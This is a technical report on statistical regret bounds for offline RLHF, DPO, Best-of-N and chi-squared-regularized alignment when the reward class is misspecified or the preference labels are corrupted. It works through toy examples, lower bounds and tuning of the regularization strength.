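# Regret bounds for offline RLHF when the reward class is wrong or the preference labels are corrupted

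## Offline preference learning, its standard guarantee, and two ways its assumptions fail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model, usually a language model, on people's judgments about which of two responses is better. In the offline version, people compare a fixed batch of response pairs before training begins, and the algorithm learns using only those comparisons. Statistical theory, most of it from 2023 onward, bounds how much worse the trained model can be than some better model.

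The early bounds assume that the algorithm's set of candidate reward functions contains the true reward, the function that drives people's preferences, and that the labels follow a known probability model. Real datasets are unlikely to satisfy either assumption exactly. Theorems that drop one of them have an additional error term, which in many cases does not shrink with more data. Two important questions are how much optimizing the policy enlarges this term and whether a better algorithm could prevent that.

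### From comparisons to a policy

A prompt x comes from a fixed distribution. A *policy* π gives each possible response y a probability π(y|x), so a language model is a policy. The *reference policy* π_ref, typically a model after supervised fine-tuning, independently produces two responses to x, and a person marks the better one. Repeating this n times yields the dataset.

The usual assumption about the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It posits a true reward r⋆(x, y) for every response and sets

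P(y beats y′) = σ(r⋆(x, y) − r⋆(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

As a toy example for the quantities that follow, suppose one prompt has three possible responses: a plain answer with true reward 1, a vague one with reward 0 and an excellent one with reward 2. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Out of 1,000 pairs, about 400 will compare plain with vague, 100 plain with excellent, and 80 vague with excellent. The remaining 420 contain the same response twice and carry no information. The best response therefore appears in the fewest useful comparisons, which is the basic difficulty of the offline problem.

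The standard method has two stages. The first fits a reward function r̂ by maximum likelihood, choosing from a *reward class* (such as all the functions a given neural network can represent) the function that makes the labels in the dataset most probable. If y⁺ is the winner of each pair and y⁻ is the loser, r̂ is the function r that maximizes the sum of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset. The second stage finds a policy π that maximizes the average r̂ minus a penalty for moving away from π_ref. The penalty is usually β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average under π of log(π/π_ref), and β is called the *regularization strength*. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r̂(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. If the reward fit in the toy case were perfect, β = 1 would raise the probability of the excellent answer from 0.10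 to about 0.30, and β = 0.5 would raise it to 0.57.

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on reward differences, so adding any prompt-dependent amount b(x) to the reward leaves every comparison probability unchanged, as Latham and Moharrami (2026) note in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*. For example, rewards of 101, 100 and 102 for three responses to a prompt give the same label probabilities as rewards of 1, 0 and 2. The shift doesn't change how policies rank, since every policy faces the same prompts and so gains the same constant. It does matter in the problem the paper studies, where a policy must give a protected group some minimum absolute reward, because comparisons don't determine the zero point from which that minimum is measured.

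Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts this invariance to use and skips the explicit reward model. Solving the closed form above for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels in every comparison. One can therefore substitute the expression into the likelihood and maximize over policies directly:

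sum over the dataset of log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

DPO has an implicit reward class, because each policy it can choose corresponds to a reward function. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) treats assuming that the policy class contains the optimal regularized policy as equivalent to assuming that the reward class contains the true reward. A theorem about wrong reward classes is therefore relevant to DPO too.

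### Regret and coverage

J(π) denotes the true expected reward of a policy π, averaged over prompts and the policy's responses. The *regret* of a learned policy π̂, also called its suboptimality gap, is J(π) − J(π̂), where π is a *comparator policy* chosen by the analyst, often but not always the optimal policy. In the toy case, a learned policy that always gives the plain answer has regret 1 against the policy that always gives the excellent one, and regret 0.5 against a policy that tosses a fair coin between the two. Regret measures only true reward, without the KL penalty.

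The achievable regret depends on how well the data cover the comparator, which the literature measures in several ways. The *coverage coefficient* C^π is the average, under π, of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The *density-ratio bound* C∞ is the largest value of this ratio. C∞ is never smaller than C^π, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) mentions softmax policies whose C∞ is exponentially large while C^π stays nearly constant. Up to a shift and a scaling, C^π is the chi-squared divergence between π and π_ref, a stricter measure than KL.

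Neither number depends on how similar responses are to one another. But if the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), with d known features φ and unknown weights θ, data about one response also help with other responses that have similar features. The *relative condition number* κ accounts for this. It is a ratio of two averages, each of the squared difference between two responses' features along a given direction. In the numerator, one response is drawn from π and the other from π_ref. In the denominator, both are drawn from π_ref, as in the data. The direction is the one that makes the ratio largest. (This is Zhou and colleagues' definition, with the data-generating policy as the baseline.) It follows from the definition that κ cannot exceed C∞.

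With a single feature there is only one direction, so the toy case needs only arithmetic. The coin-tossing comparator gives the plain answer and the excellent answer half the time each, with probability ratios of 1 and 5, so C^π = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 and C∞ = 5. For κ, we consider two possible features. The first is 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones, where the plain answer is short and the other two are long. The second is 1 only for answers that contain a worked derivation, which here is just the excellent one.

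| Comparator | C^π | C∞ | κ, feature "long" | κ, feature "derivation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference policy itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain or excellent, by coin toss | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Always excellent | 10 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

In the column for "long", κ = 1 means that the data cover the excellent answer as well as they cover anything, because the vague answer is also long and appears often. But that conclusion is only as reliable as the linear model behind it. A reward that depends only on length must give the vague and excellent answers the same score, although their true rewards are 0 and 2, respectively.

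### The guarantee when both assumptions hold

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved the first guarantees of this kind, for linear rewards under the Bradley-Terry model. They first bound the error of the maximum-likelihood fit. With high probability, and leaving aside a small regularizing term, the root-mean-square error in the fitted reward differences across the dataset's pairs is at most a constant times √(d/n), divided by γ, the smallest slope of σ over the range of possible reward gaps. The √n comes from ordinary sampling error, since a win rate estimated from n labels is off by roughly 1/√n. Dividing by γ converts an error in win rates into an error in rewards, and it can make the bound much larger. When the reward gap grows from 5 to 6, for example, the win rate only rises from 99.3% to 99.8%,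 so labels hardly distinguish the two gaps. The factor 1/γ grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

A reward model that fits the data well can still produce a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four responses in which the greedy policy, which maximizes the fitted reward, has expected regret of at least 0.1 at every sample size above one. This happens even though the reward class contains the true reward and the labels are clean. Maximizing the fitted reward favors responses whose reward is overestimated, and the largest overestimates tend to occur where data are scarce.

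The remedy is *pessimism*. The algorithm keeps a *confidence set* of all the reward functions that fit the data nearly as well as the best fit, scores each policy by the least favorable reward in the set, and chooses the policy with the highest score. In the four-response problem, the pessimistic policy's regret falls as 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues built the confidence set as an ellipsoid around the fitted weights θ. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to general reward classes, including neural networks, by keeping every function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the maximum.

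Their score for a policy π is the minimum, over the confidence set, of π's reward minus the reward of a baseline policy, which can be π_ref. They subtract a baseline because comparisons only determine differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison between them involves the feature difference (0, 1), so no amount of data constrains the weight on the first coordinate, and the uncertainty about either response's reward on its own is unbounded. Subtracting the second response's features from both sets the first coordinate to zero, which removes the problem. Zhou and colleagues point out that the original bound does not specify what to subtract, and that subtracting nothing can make the coverage factor grow like √n, which cancels the benefit of more data.

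The proof that pessimism works is short, and it is worth following because both failures break it in an identifiable place:

1. The true reward is in the confidence set, so the learned policy's true advantage over the baseline is at least its pessimistic score.
2. The learned policy has the highest pessimistic score of all, so its score is at least the comparator's.
3. The comparator's score comes from some particular reward function in the set. That function fits the data almost as well as the true reward, so the two disagree about reward differences, on the data, by an amount of order 1/√n.
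4. Under the comparator they may disagree by more, but at most by a coverage factor. Zhan and colleagues define their factor as exactly this, the largest possible ratio of the disagreement under the comparator to the root-mean-square disagreement on the data.

The regret is at most the coverage factor times a term of order 1/√n. Zhan and colleagues' full bound is a constant times (coverage factor) × (1/γ) × √(log N / n), where N measures the size of the reward class and log N is roughly d for linear rewards. For single responses, the coverage factor is at most √C∞. For linear rewards, Zhou and colleagues bound the corresponding factor by a multiple of √(dκ).

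The four steps require the data to cover only the comparator, not the learned policy. This is the main advantage over greedy methods and plain DPO, whose guarantees depend on the worst coverage of any policy the algorithm might have chosen. The drawback is that searching over policies and confidence sets is computationally hard in general. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) obtains a comparable guarantee, of order √(C^π/n) for the comparator π, with a one-line change to the DPO objective.

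For regret as defined above, the 1/√n rate cannot be improved in general. Zhu and colleagues proved that on some linear problems every algorithm has regret of at least a constant times coverage times √(d/n). Zhan and colleagues have a similar lower bound of order √((C − 1)/n) for large n, where C is a cap on the density ratio. Learning from preferences instead of numerical rewards does not seem to worsen the rate. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 1/√n for an offline RLHF method with linear function approximation and adequate coverage, the same as in standard offline reinforcement learning. However, *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) shows that the error can fall as fast as 1/n if the KL penalty counts as part of the goal, though its algorithm collects fresh comparisons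 in a second stage.

### A reward class without the true reward

A reward class is *realizable* if it contains the true reward, up to a shift per prompt, and *misspecified* otherwise. Misspecification arises easily. Latham and Moharrami observe that fitting a linear layer on a frozen neural encoder does not by itself make the true reward linear in the encoder's features, and that the resulting approximation error need not shrink with more preference data.

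There are two common ways to measure how far off a reward function r is. The *average reward error* ε₂ is the root-mean-square gap between r and r⋆ on responses from the reference policy. The *pointwise reward error* ε∞ is the largest gap over all prompts and responses. ε₂ is never larger than ε∞, and it can be much smaller, because a rare response contributes little to an average. With preference data it makes sense to compute both after choosing the most favorable shift for each prompt, since the comparisons cannot determine the shift anyway. (For ε₂ this agrees neatly with what the data measure: the root-mean-square error in reward differences between two independent reference responses is √2 times ε₂ after the best shift.)

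The toy case with the feature "long" has both kinds of error. The plain answer wins about 64% of its comparisons with long answers because most of those long answers are vague. So even with unlimited data, maximum likelihood assigns short answers a higher reward than long ones. The fitted reward's average error is about 0.57, but its error on the excellent answer is about 1.6. Any algorithm that maximizes this reward will choose the plain answer, with regret 1 against the excellent one. A richer class would fix this example, but the theorems apply to a fixed class.

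Step 1 of the proof fails because the true reward is missing from the confidence set, so the pessimistic score is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. Repairs such as enlarging the confidence set add the approximation error to the regret bound, and that error may be amplified. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyzes ordinary least-squares regression with a pointwise error, where the density ratio between test and training distributions can multiply the error due to misspecification. This effect is called *misspecification amplification*. Policy optimization is prone to it because optimizing moves probability away from where the reference policy put it. For average error, the multiplier is typically the square root of a coverage coefficient.

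### Labels that are wrong

In the mildest form of label noise, each label flips independently with probability η, the *flip rate*. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) uses this model. If the better response would have won with probability p, it now wins with probability η + (1 − 2η)p. All win rates move toward one half, but they keep their order as long as η is below one half. A data collector may also flip labels deliberately, at random with a known probability, to protect annotators' privacy. This technique dates from the 1960s and is called randomized response.

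Zhou and colleagues consider an adversary who inspects the whole dataset and then sets up to αn of the labels at will, where α is the *corrupted fraction*. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) lets the adversary rewrite the compared responses as well as the labels.

The toy case shows how much it matters which labels are corrupted. Comparisons between the plain and the excellent answer make up 10% of the dataset, and the excellent answer wins 73% of them. Random flips at a rate of 2.4% would lower that figure to 72%. An adversary who may alter 2.4% of the dataset can target only those comparisons and make the excellent answer lose most of them. More data would not help, because the number of comparisons the adversary may alter grows in proportion to n.

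Many of the resulting bounds have the form

regret ≤ a/√n + b,

where b depends on ε₂, ε∞ or α and on coverage, but not on n. A hundredfold increase in data divides the first term by ten and leaves b alone, and this is what it means for an error term to survive infinite data. In the bound of Zhou and colleagues for label corruption, for instance, b is proportional to √(dκ) × √α/γ.

An upper bound on regret may contain a term that does not vanish as the sample grows only because the analysis is loose or the algorithm is poor. For example, the greedy policy of Zhu and colleagues had regret of at least 0.1 at every sample size, and pessimism removed this constant regret without any change in the data. Proving that b is unavoidable requires a lower bound that holds for every algorithm.

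### Notation

Notation varies widely between papers. For example, ε may stand for a reward error, a flip rate, a corrupted fraction, a privacy level or a target regret, so copying a theorem from one paper into another's notation can easily change its meaning. From here on, this report uses the symbols in the second column.

| Quantity | Symbol | In the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward error | ε₂ | ε_RM in Huang and colleagues (2025), for one prompt at a time |
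| Pointwise reward error | ε∞ | ε_k in Latham and Moharrami, as an upper bound |
| Flip rate | η | 1/(1 + e^ε) in Zhou and colleagues, where ε is the privacy level and η switches pessimism on or off |
| Corrupted fraction | α | ε in Mandal and colleagues |
| Relative condition number | κ | α in Mandal and colleagues, who use κ for a constant of the link function σ, as do Zhan and colleagues |
| Regularization strength | β | 1/η in Zhao and colleagues, η in Latham and Moharrami |

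## How coverage multiplies the error of a fixed reward model

In the simplest case, the learner receives a fixed reward model r̂ with average reward error ε₂ and can learn nothing more about the true reward r⋆. The question is then how much regret this error can cause when a policy acts on r̂.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al., 2025) formalizes this case for choosing responses at inference time. For a fixed prompt, the algorithm can draw any number of responses from π_ref. It receives each response's probability under π_ref and its score under r̂, then outputs one response, so it defines a policy π̂. The true reward could be a person's approval or whether a program passes its tests. The number of draws measures computation, but the lower bound below holds for any number of draws. It also applies to the second stage of standard RLHF, which likewise has access only to π_ref and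 r̂.

### Where the regret comes from

Let Δ(y) = r⋆(y) − r̂(y) be the reward model's error on response y, and let E_π denote an average over responses from π. Adding and subtracting r̂ splits the regret against a comparator π into three parts:

J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π[Δ] + (E_π[r̂] − E_π̂[r̂]) − E_π̂[Δ].

The part in parentheses is the comparator's advantage as measured by r̂. If π̂ maximizes r̂, this advantage is zero or negative, and we can drop it. That leaves

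regret ≤ E_π|Δ| + E_π̂|Δ|,

the reward error under the comparator plus the reward error under the learned policy.

We only know the size of the error under π_ref, however, so we need to convert an average under π into an average under π_ref. This is called a change of measure. Multiplying and dividing by √π_ref(y) gives

E_π|Δ| = Σ_y [π(y)/√π_ref(y)] × [√π_ref(y) · |Δ(y)|].

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the first factors' summed squares times the square root of the second factors' summed squares. The first factors' squares add up to Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y), which is the coverage coefficient C^π. The second factors' squares add up to Σ π_ref(y)Δ(y)², which is ε₂². Hence E_π|Δ| ≤ ε₂√C^π. The same argument works for π̂, so

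regret ≤ ε₂√C^π + ε₂√C^π̂.

With many prompts, applying Cauchy-Schwarz again across prompts gives the same formula, with ε₂² and the coverage coefficients averaged over prompts.

The conversion is exact when |Δ| is proportional to π/π_ref, so that the reward model is most wrong where π has raised probabilities the most. If π always gives one response, and that response has probability 1/C under π_ref, the conversion is exact when the reward model is wrong only on that response. The error there is then ε₂√C, since (1/C) × (ε₂√C)² = ε₂².

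The two terms have the same form, but the second can be much larger because the optimizer selects π̂ for high values of r̂, whereas the analyst chooses the comparator. Suppose that ε₂ = 0.01 and the comparator has C^π = 4, so the first term is 0.02. If the highest-scoring response has reference probability 1 in 10,000, a policy that always gives it has C^π̂ = 10,000, and the second term is 1. The reward model can be off by 1 on that response, because an error of 1 there and no error elsewhere gives ε₂ = 0.01.

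An example in the 2024 paper *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* shows that the second term can stay large as the dataset grows. Huang and colleagues consider a common response with reference probability 1/2 and true reward 1/2, and two rare responses with reference probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons. One rare response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. The reward class contains only two functions, which differ only in which rare response they favor. With a probability that approaches about 14% as n grows, neither rare response appears in the data, so maximum likelihood has no basis for choosing between the two functions and may pick the wrong one. If it does, ε₂ = 1/√n, which shrinks as n grows, but a policy that maximizes r̂ always gives the rare response with reward 0, for which C^π̂ = 2n. The factors of n cancel in the second term, and the policy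 has regret 1/2 against the common response at every sample size. Huang and colleagues note that the two-term bound is tight for algorithms without pessimism, such as DPO.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a similar bound from the correlation ρ between a proxy reward and the true reward on a base policy's behavior. For a language model that answers once, with π_ref as the base policy, it becomes

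true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)(C^π − 1))],

where both gains are relative to π_ref and in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. At a correlation of 0.9, a policy with C^π = 2 has to raise the proxy by 0.44 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true improvement. With C^π = 101, it has to raise the proxy by 4.4. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran an RLHF experiment in which a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. Optimizing the proxy without any penalty lowered the median true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, even though the two rewards were correlated on the base policy's responses.

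### A lower bound for every algorithm

An algorithm that stays close to π_ref could avoid the second term. The first term depends only on the comparator, and a small example shows that no algorithm can remove it.

Suppose responses A and B each have reference probability 1/C. The reward model r̂ scores every response 0, which is correct except that one of A and B has true reward ε₂√C. The average squared error is (1/C) × (ε₂√C)² = ε₂², as required. The comparator always gives the response with positive reward, so its coverage coefficient is C and its expected reward is ε₂√C.

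Even a learner who knows all of this except which response is good can only guess. If it gives A with probability p and B with probability q, its expected reward is pε₂√C when A is good and qε₂√C when B is good. The average is (p + q)/2 × ε₂√C, which is at most half of what the comparator earns. So the learner's regret is at least ½ε₂√C in at least one of the two cases. Drawing more responses from π_ref doesn't help, because both cases produce the same draws and the same scores.

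For C = 100 and ε₂ = 0.01, A and B each appear 1% of the time, the good one has reward 0.1, and the regret is at least 0.05. Increasing C to 2,500 with the same ε₂ raises this minimum to 0.25. The good response is now much rarer, so the reward model can make a much larger error on it without increasing its average error.

| C | Reference probability of A and of B | True reward of the good one | Minimum regret in the example |
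|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2,500 | 0.04% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.5 |

If rewards cannot exceed 1, the example fails beyond the last row because the good response would need a reward greater than 1.

The factor of one half comes from having only two candidates. If one of 100 equally likely responses earns 0.1 and the learner can't tell which, it picks the right one with probability 1/100 and has an average regret of 0.099, nearly ε₂√C.

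The general result is Proposition 2.3 of Huang and colleagues. Take any reference policy, any algorithm and any C between 16 and the largest coverage coefficient a policy can have, which is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest response. Then there are a reward model with average error at most ε₂, a true reward and a comparator with coverage coefficient at most C for which

regret ≥ ¼√(C · ε₂²) = ¼ε₂√C.

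At ε₂ = 0.01 this is 0.025 for C = 100 and 0.125 for C = 2,500. The constant is half that of the two-response example, but the proposition doesn't require a specially chosen reference policy.

The proof again sets r̂ to 0 everywhere. The learner's policy π̂ depends only on π_ref and r̂, so the analyst can choose the true reward after seeing π̂. Given any comparator π, the analyst makes r⋆ proportional to (π − π̂)/π_ref, so that it is high where the comparator puts more probability than the learner and low where it puts less. After scaling r⋆ to have average error ε₂, the regret is exactly ε₂√D, where D = Σ (π(y) − π̂(y))²/π_ref(y). It remains to find a comparator for which D is large, and there are two cases:

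1. If the learner has moved far from the reference policy, with C^π̂ above C/8, the comparator is π_ref itself. Then D = C^π̂ − 1, which is at least C/16 because C is at least 16. The learner loses to the policy it started from.
2. If the learner has stayed close, with C^π̂ at most C/8, the comparator is a mixture of π_ref and the policy with the largest coverage coefficient. The weights are such that the mixture's own coefficient lies between C/2 and C. Then D is at least C/8, and the learner has missed reward that the mixture collects.

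The first case has no counterpart in the two-response example, where a wrong guess costs nothing except the missed reward. In general, trusting r̂ in rarely sampled territory can leave the learner worse off than doing nothing, while doing nothing has regret of the same order against some other comparator. (The proof does not cap the size of the true reward, so with bounded rewards the formula can hold only while ε₂√C is small enough.)

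The same paper gives an algorithm, based on chi-squared regularization, whose regret is at most a constant times ε₂√C^π for a chosen comparator π. So in this setting, the term that depends on the learned policy is avoidable, but the comparator's term is not. Later work uses ε₂√C^π as a benchmark. For example, *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) adds noise when selecting responses to protect the privacy of the people behind the training data, and analyzes how much noise can be added before the regret exceeds this level.

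Submitting several responses helps only partly. In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) let the algorithm submit k responses and count only the best one. When there is a single best response, they prove that the optimal worst-case regret is of order ε_opt + √(ε₂²C/k), where ε_opt is the reward model's error on that response and C is 1 divided by its reference probability. Only the second term shrinks as k grows, and the first can be as large as ε₂√C. In the two-response example, submitting both A and B removes the regret entirely, but with 100 candidates, submitting two includes the good one only 2% of the time.

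### Other measures of error, and other information

The lower bound describes the worst case, where the reward model's errors fall where they hurt π̂ most. A real reward model's errors may fall elsewhere. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be conservative because average squared error may not be the tightest measure of reward model quality.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to measuring reward-model error by ε₂, because doubling every score in r̂ changes ε₂ but not which response scores highest. They also doubt that expected reward means much when people only compare responses, and they study the win rate against π_ref instead. This changes which errors matter. If a comparator gives a response worth 100 one percent of the time, that response adds 1 to the comparator's expected reward but at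 most one percentage point to its win rate. Sriraman and Block point out that earlier lower bounds depend on such rare, high-reward responses.

Coverage still multiplies the error under their measure. They define the pairwise error ε_pw as the average disagreement between r̂ and r⋆ about which of two reference responses wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Up to a logarithmic factor, the best algorithm's worst-case regret in win rate is the minimum over M of

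M · ε_pw + (the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the reference probability).

If the comparator's density ratio is bounded by C∞, setting M = C∞ makes the second part zero and leaves C∞ε_pw. In terms of the coverage coefficient, the bound is of order √(C^π · ε_pw). The two-response example is still a problem. With C = 100, the good response beats or ties the reference policy's answers, giving it a win rate of 99.5%, while the other rare response has a win rate of 49.5%.

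A more important limitation is that the proposition concerns only the information in r̂, which may be much less than the comparisons used to train it contain. Suppose the learner in the two-response example still has those comparisons, generated by the Bradley-Terry model, and can fit a separate reward for every response. With C = 100, the good response wins 52.5% of its comparisons with ordinary responses, and the bad one wins 50%. About 1,600 such comparisons would put the good response's win rate two standard errors above one half. Roughly 2% of pairs match the good response with an ordinary one, so the dataset would need about 80,000 pairs. A learner with enough of the original data and a richer reward class can therefore avoid the regret of 0.05, which is unavoidable given r̂ alone.

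Changing the loss function can sometimes remove misspecification error without a richer reward class. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies data with numerical rewards, where the true reward is a function in the class plus an arbitrary amount that depends only on the prompt. Its error bound for fitting the rewards directly has a misspecification term that more data does not remove. Fitting the differences between rewards for the same prompt cancels the extra amount and removes this term. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that either two-stage RLHF or DPO can perform better on the same preferences, depending on the kind of misspecification.

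New comparisons can remove the limit as well. In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) study a learner that uses several flawed reward models as hints while it keeps asking people to compare responses. Its total regret over T rounds, measured with the KL penalty included, eventually grows only as √T up to logarithmic factors. Average regret per round therefore tends to zero even if every reward model is wrong, provided the policy class contains the optimal regularized policy.

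## How reward error grows as optimization gets stronger: Best-of-N, KL and chi-squared penalties

In the regret bound ε₂√C^π + ε₂√C^π̂, the comparator's term is unavoidable in the worst case, but the learned policy's term depends on how strongly the algorithm optimizes r̂ and by what method. Best-of-N sampling, KL penalties and chi-squared penalties can each optimize weakly or strongly, but their regret can differ greatly even with the same flawed reward model.

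### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N draws N responses from π_ref and returns the one that r̂ scores highest. With N = 1 it reproduces π_ref, and raising N strengthens the optimization.

Best-of-N can return a response y only if y is among its draws, which happens with probability at most N·π_ref(y). Its density ratio is therefore at most N, and so is its coverage coefficient. By the earlier Cauchy-Schwarz argument, the reward error under Best-of-N is at most ε₂√N.

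A small N creates a different problem, because the draws may include nothing as good as the comparator's responses. C^π is the comparator's average density ratio, so by Markov's inequality at most a fraction C^π/M of the comparator's responses have a ratio above M. For the other responses, M times a logarithmic factor draws from π_ref are enough to find one distributed like the comparator's. Missing the responses with ratios above M lowers the expected reward by at most R_max·C^π/M, where R_max is the largest possible reward.

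In their 2025 paper on Best-of-N, Huang and colleagues combine the two costs. Once N exceeds a constant times C^π·log(R_max/ε₂), the regret is at most a constant times

R_max · C^π · log(R_max/ε₂)/N + √(N·ε₂²).

If we set R_max = 1 and ignore the constant and the logarithm, C^π/N + ε₂√N is smallest at N = (2C^π/ε₂)^(2/3).

| C^π | ε₂ | Best N | C^π/N + ε₂√N at the best N | ε₂√C^π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
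| 4 | 0.01 | 86 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 400 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 737 | 0.41 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 3,420 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Making the reward model ten times as accurate divides ε₂√C^π by ten but the Best-of-N figure by only 10^(2/3) ≈ 4.6. Overshooting the best N also increases the error term ε₂√N. In the first row, N = 8,192 would raise it to 0.91, nearly the whole range of the reward.

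A small example shows that regret can actually grow with N. Suppose all responses are equally good except one, which has reference probability 1/N and a true reward lower by ε₂√N. The reward model is right about the others but scores the bad response slightly above them, so its average error is about ε₂. Best-of-N returns the bad response whenever it draws it, which happens about 63% of the time. For ε₂ = 0.01 and N = 400, the bad response is worse by 0.2, and the regret against a policy that avoids it is about 0.13. Poor coverage does not explain this regret, since that policy's coverage coefficient is barely above 1.

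Huang and colleagues prove a general lower bound of order √(N·ε₂²), up to logarithmic factors, on problems where the comparator is well covered. They also prove that for every N there is such a problem on which Best-of-N has regret of order ε₂^(2/3). If N is small, the draws contain too little information for any algorithm to compete with the comparator, and if N is large, reward errors dominate the regret. So ε₂^(2/3) is the best rate Best-of-N can guarantee in general, even when N is chosen perfectly.

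Best-of-N does better when the density-ratio bound C∞ is small. With M = C∞, no response has a density ratio above M, and the regret from drawing too few samples falls exponentially, as exp(−N/C∞). Setting N to about C∞·log(R_max/ε₂) then gives regret of order √(C∞·ε₂²), up to a logarithmic factor. This case matters for tasks with right and wrong answers. If 5% of the reference policy's answers are correct, restricting it to those answers gives a policy with a density ratio of 20 on each. That policy's C^π and C∞ are both 20, and a well-tuned Best-of-N has close to optimal regret against it.

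### The chi-squared penalty

The chi-squared divergence between π and π_ref is ½(C^π − 1), so a penalty on it is a direct charge for coverage. The objective is

E_π[r̂] − (β/2)(C^π − 1),

and the policy that maximizes it has a closed form:

π̂(y) = π_ref(y) · max{(r̂(y) − λ)/β, 0},

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Above λ, the density ratio rises linearly with the score. Responses that score below λ get probability zero.

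In the toy case with the plain, vague and excellent answers and a perfect reward model, the chi-squared penalty with β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.65, 0.12 and 0.23, respectively. With β = 0.25, the vague answer's probability falls to zero and the other two get one half each. A KL penalty with β = 0.25 would put 91% on the excellent answer. Because the reward model is right in this example, the extra conservatism of the chi-squared penalty only lowers the reward.

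That caution comes from a cap on the density ratio. If scores lie between 0 and R_max, λ can't be below −β, because then every density ratio would exceed 1 and the probabilities would add up to more than 1. The ratio is therefore at most 1 + R_max/β, and so is C^π̂. The regret bound doesn't even need this cap. It needs only the fact that the penalty grows faster than the reward error:

1. Since π̂ maximizes the penalized objective, the comparator's advantage under r̂ is at most (β/2)(C^π − C^π̂).
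2. Adding the reward errors under both policies gives regret ≤ ε₂√C^π + (β/2)C^π + [ε₂√C^π̂ − (β/2)C^π̂].
3. The expression in brackets is at most ε₂²/(2β) for any value of C^π̂, because the penalty is linear in C^π̂ and the error grows only as its square root.

The learned policy's coverage coefficient has dropped out, leaving

regret ≤ ε₂√C^π + (β/2)C^π + ε₂²/(2β).

Up to constants, this is Theorem 4.1 of Huang and colleagues. The term (β/2)C^π is the loss from too much caution, and ε₂²/(2β) is the loss from too little. Setting β = ε₂/√C^π makes both terms equal to ½ε₂√C^π and brings the whole bound to 2ε₂√C^π. This is eight times the lower bound of ¼ε₂√C^π for any algorithm, so the rate is optimal. With ε₂ = 0.01 and C^π = 100, the best β is 0.001 and the upper bound is 0.2.

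A user may know neither ε₂ nor C^π, but a β that is ten times too large or too small only raises the bound from 2ε₂√C^π to about 6ε₂√C^π. Someone who knows ε₂ but not the coverage can set β = ε₂, which guarantees regret of at most 2ε₂C^π against every comparator at once. Best-of-N has the same tuning problem, and its rate is slower even with the best N.

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from approximately this policy without training. It draws N responses from π_ref and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then accepts each response in turn with a probability proportional to its estimated density ratio, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one extra draw. Because the density ratio is capped, N only has to be about R_max/β, times a logarithmic factor. At the best β, that is R_max√C^π/ε₂. Some dependence on 1/ε₂ is unavoidable,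 because with fewer than about 1/ε₂ draws, every algorithm has regret of order 1/N on some well-covered problem, up to logarithmic factors.

Once N is large enough, drawing more responses does not weaken the guarantee, a property that Huang and colleagues call scaling-monotonicity. Actual performance can still decline as N grows if it starts above the guarantee. In practice, N sets only the computing budget, while β sets the strength of optimization.

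### The same penalty in training

In 2024, Huang and colleagues built a chi-squared penalty into preference training. Their method, χPO, keeps the DPO objective but replaces log z with z + log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and limits how large the resulting reward differences can be. The added z comes from the chi-squared penalty, and log z comes from a KL penalty. The KL penalty is needed because DPO infers rewards from the policy's probabilities. With only the chi-squared penalty, the policy can give several responses probability zero, so their rewards can't be recovered. Any positive weight on log z yields the same guarantee.

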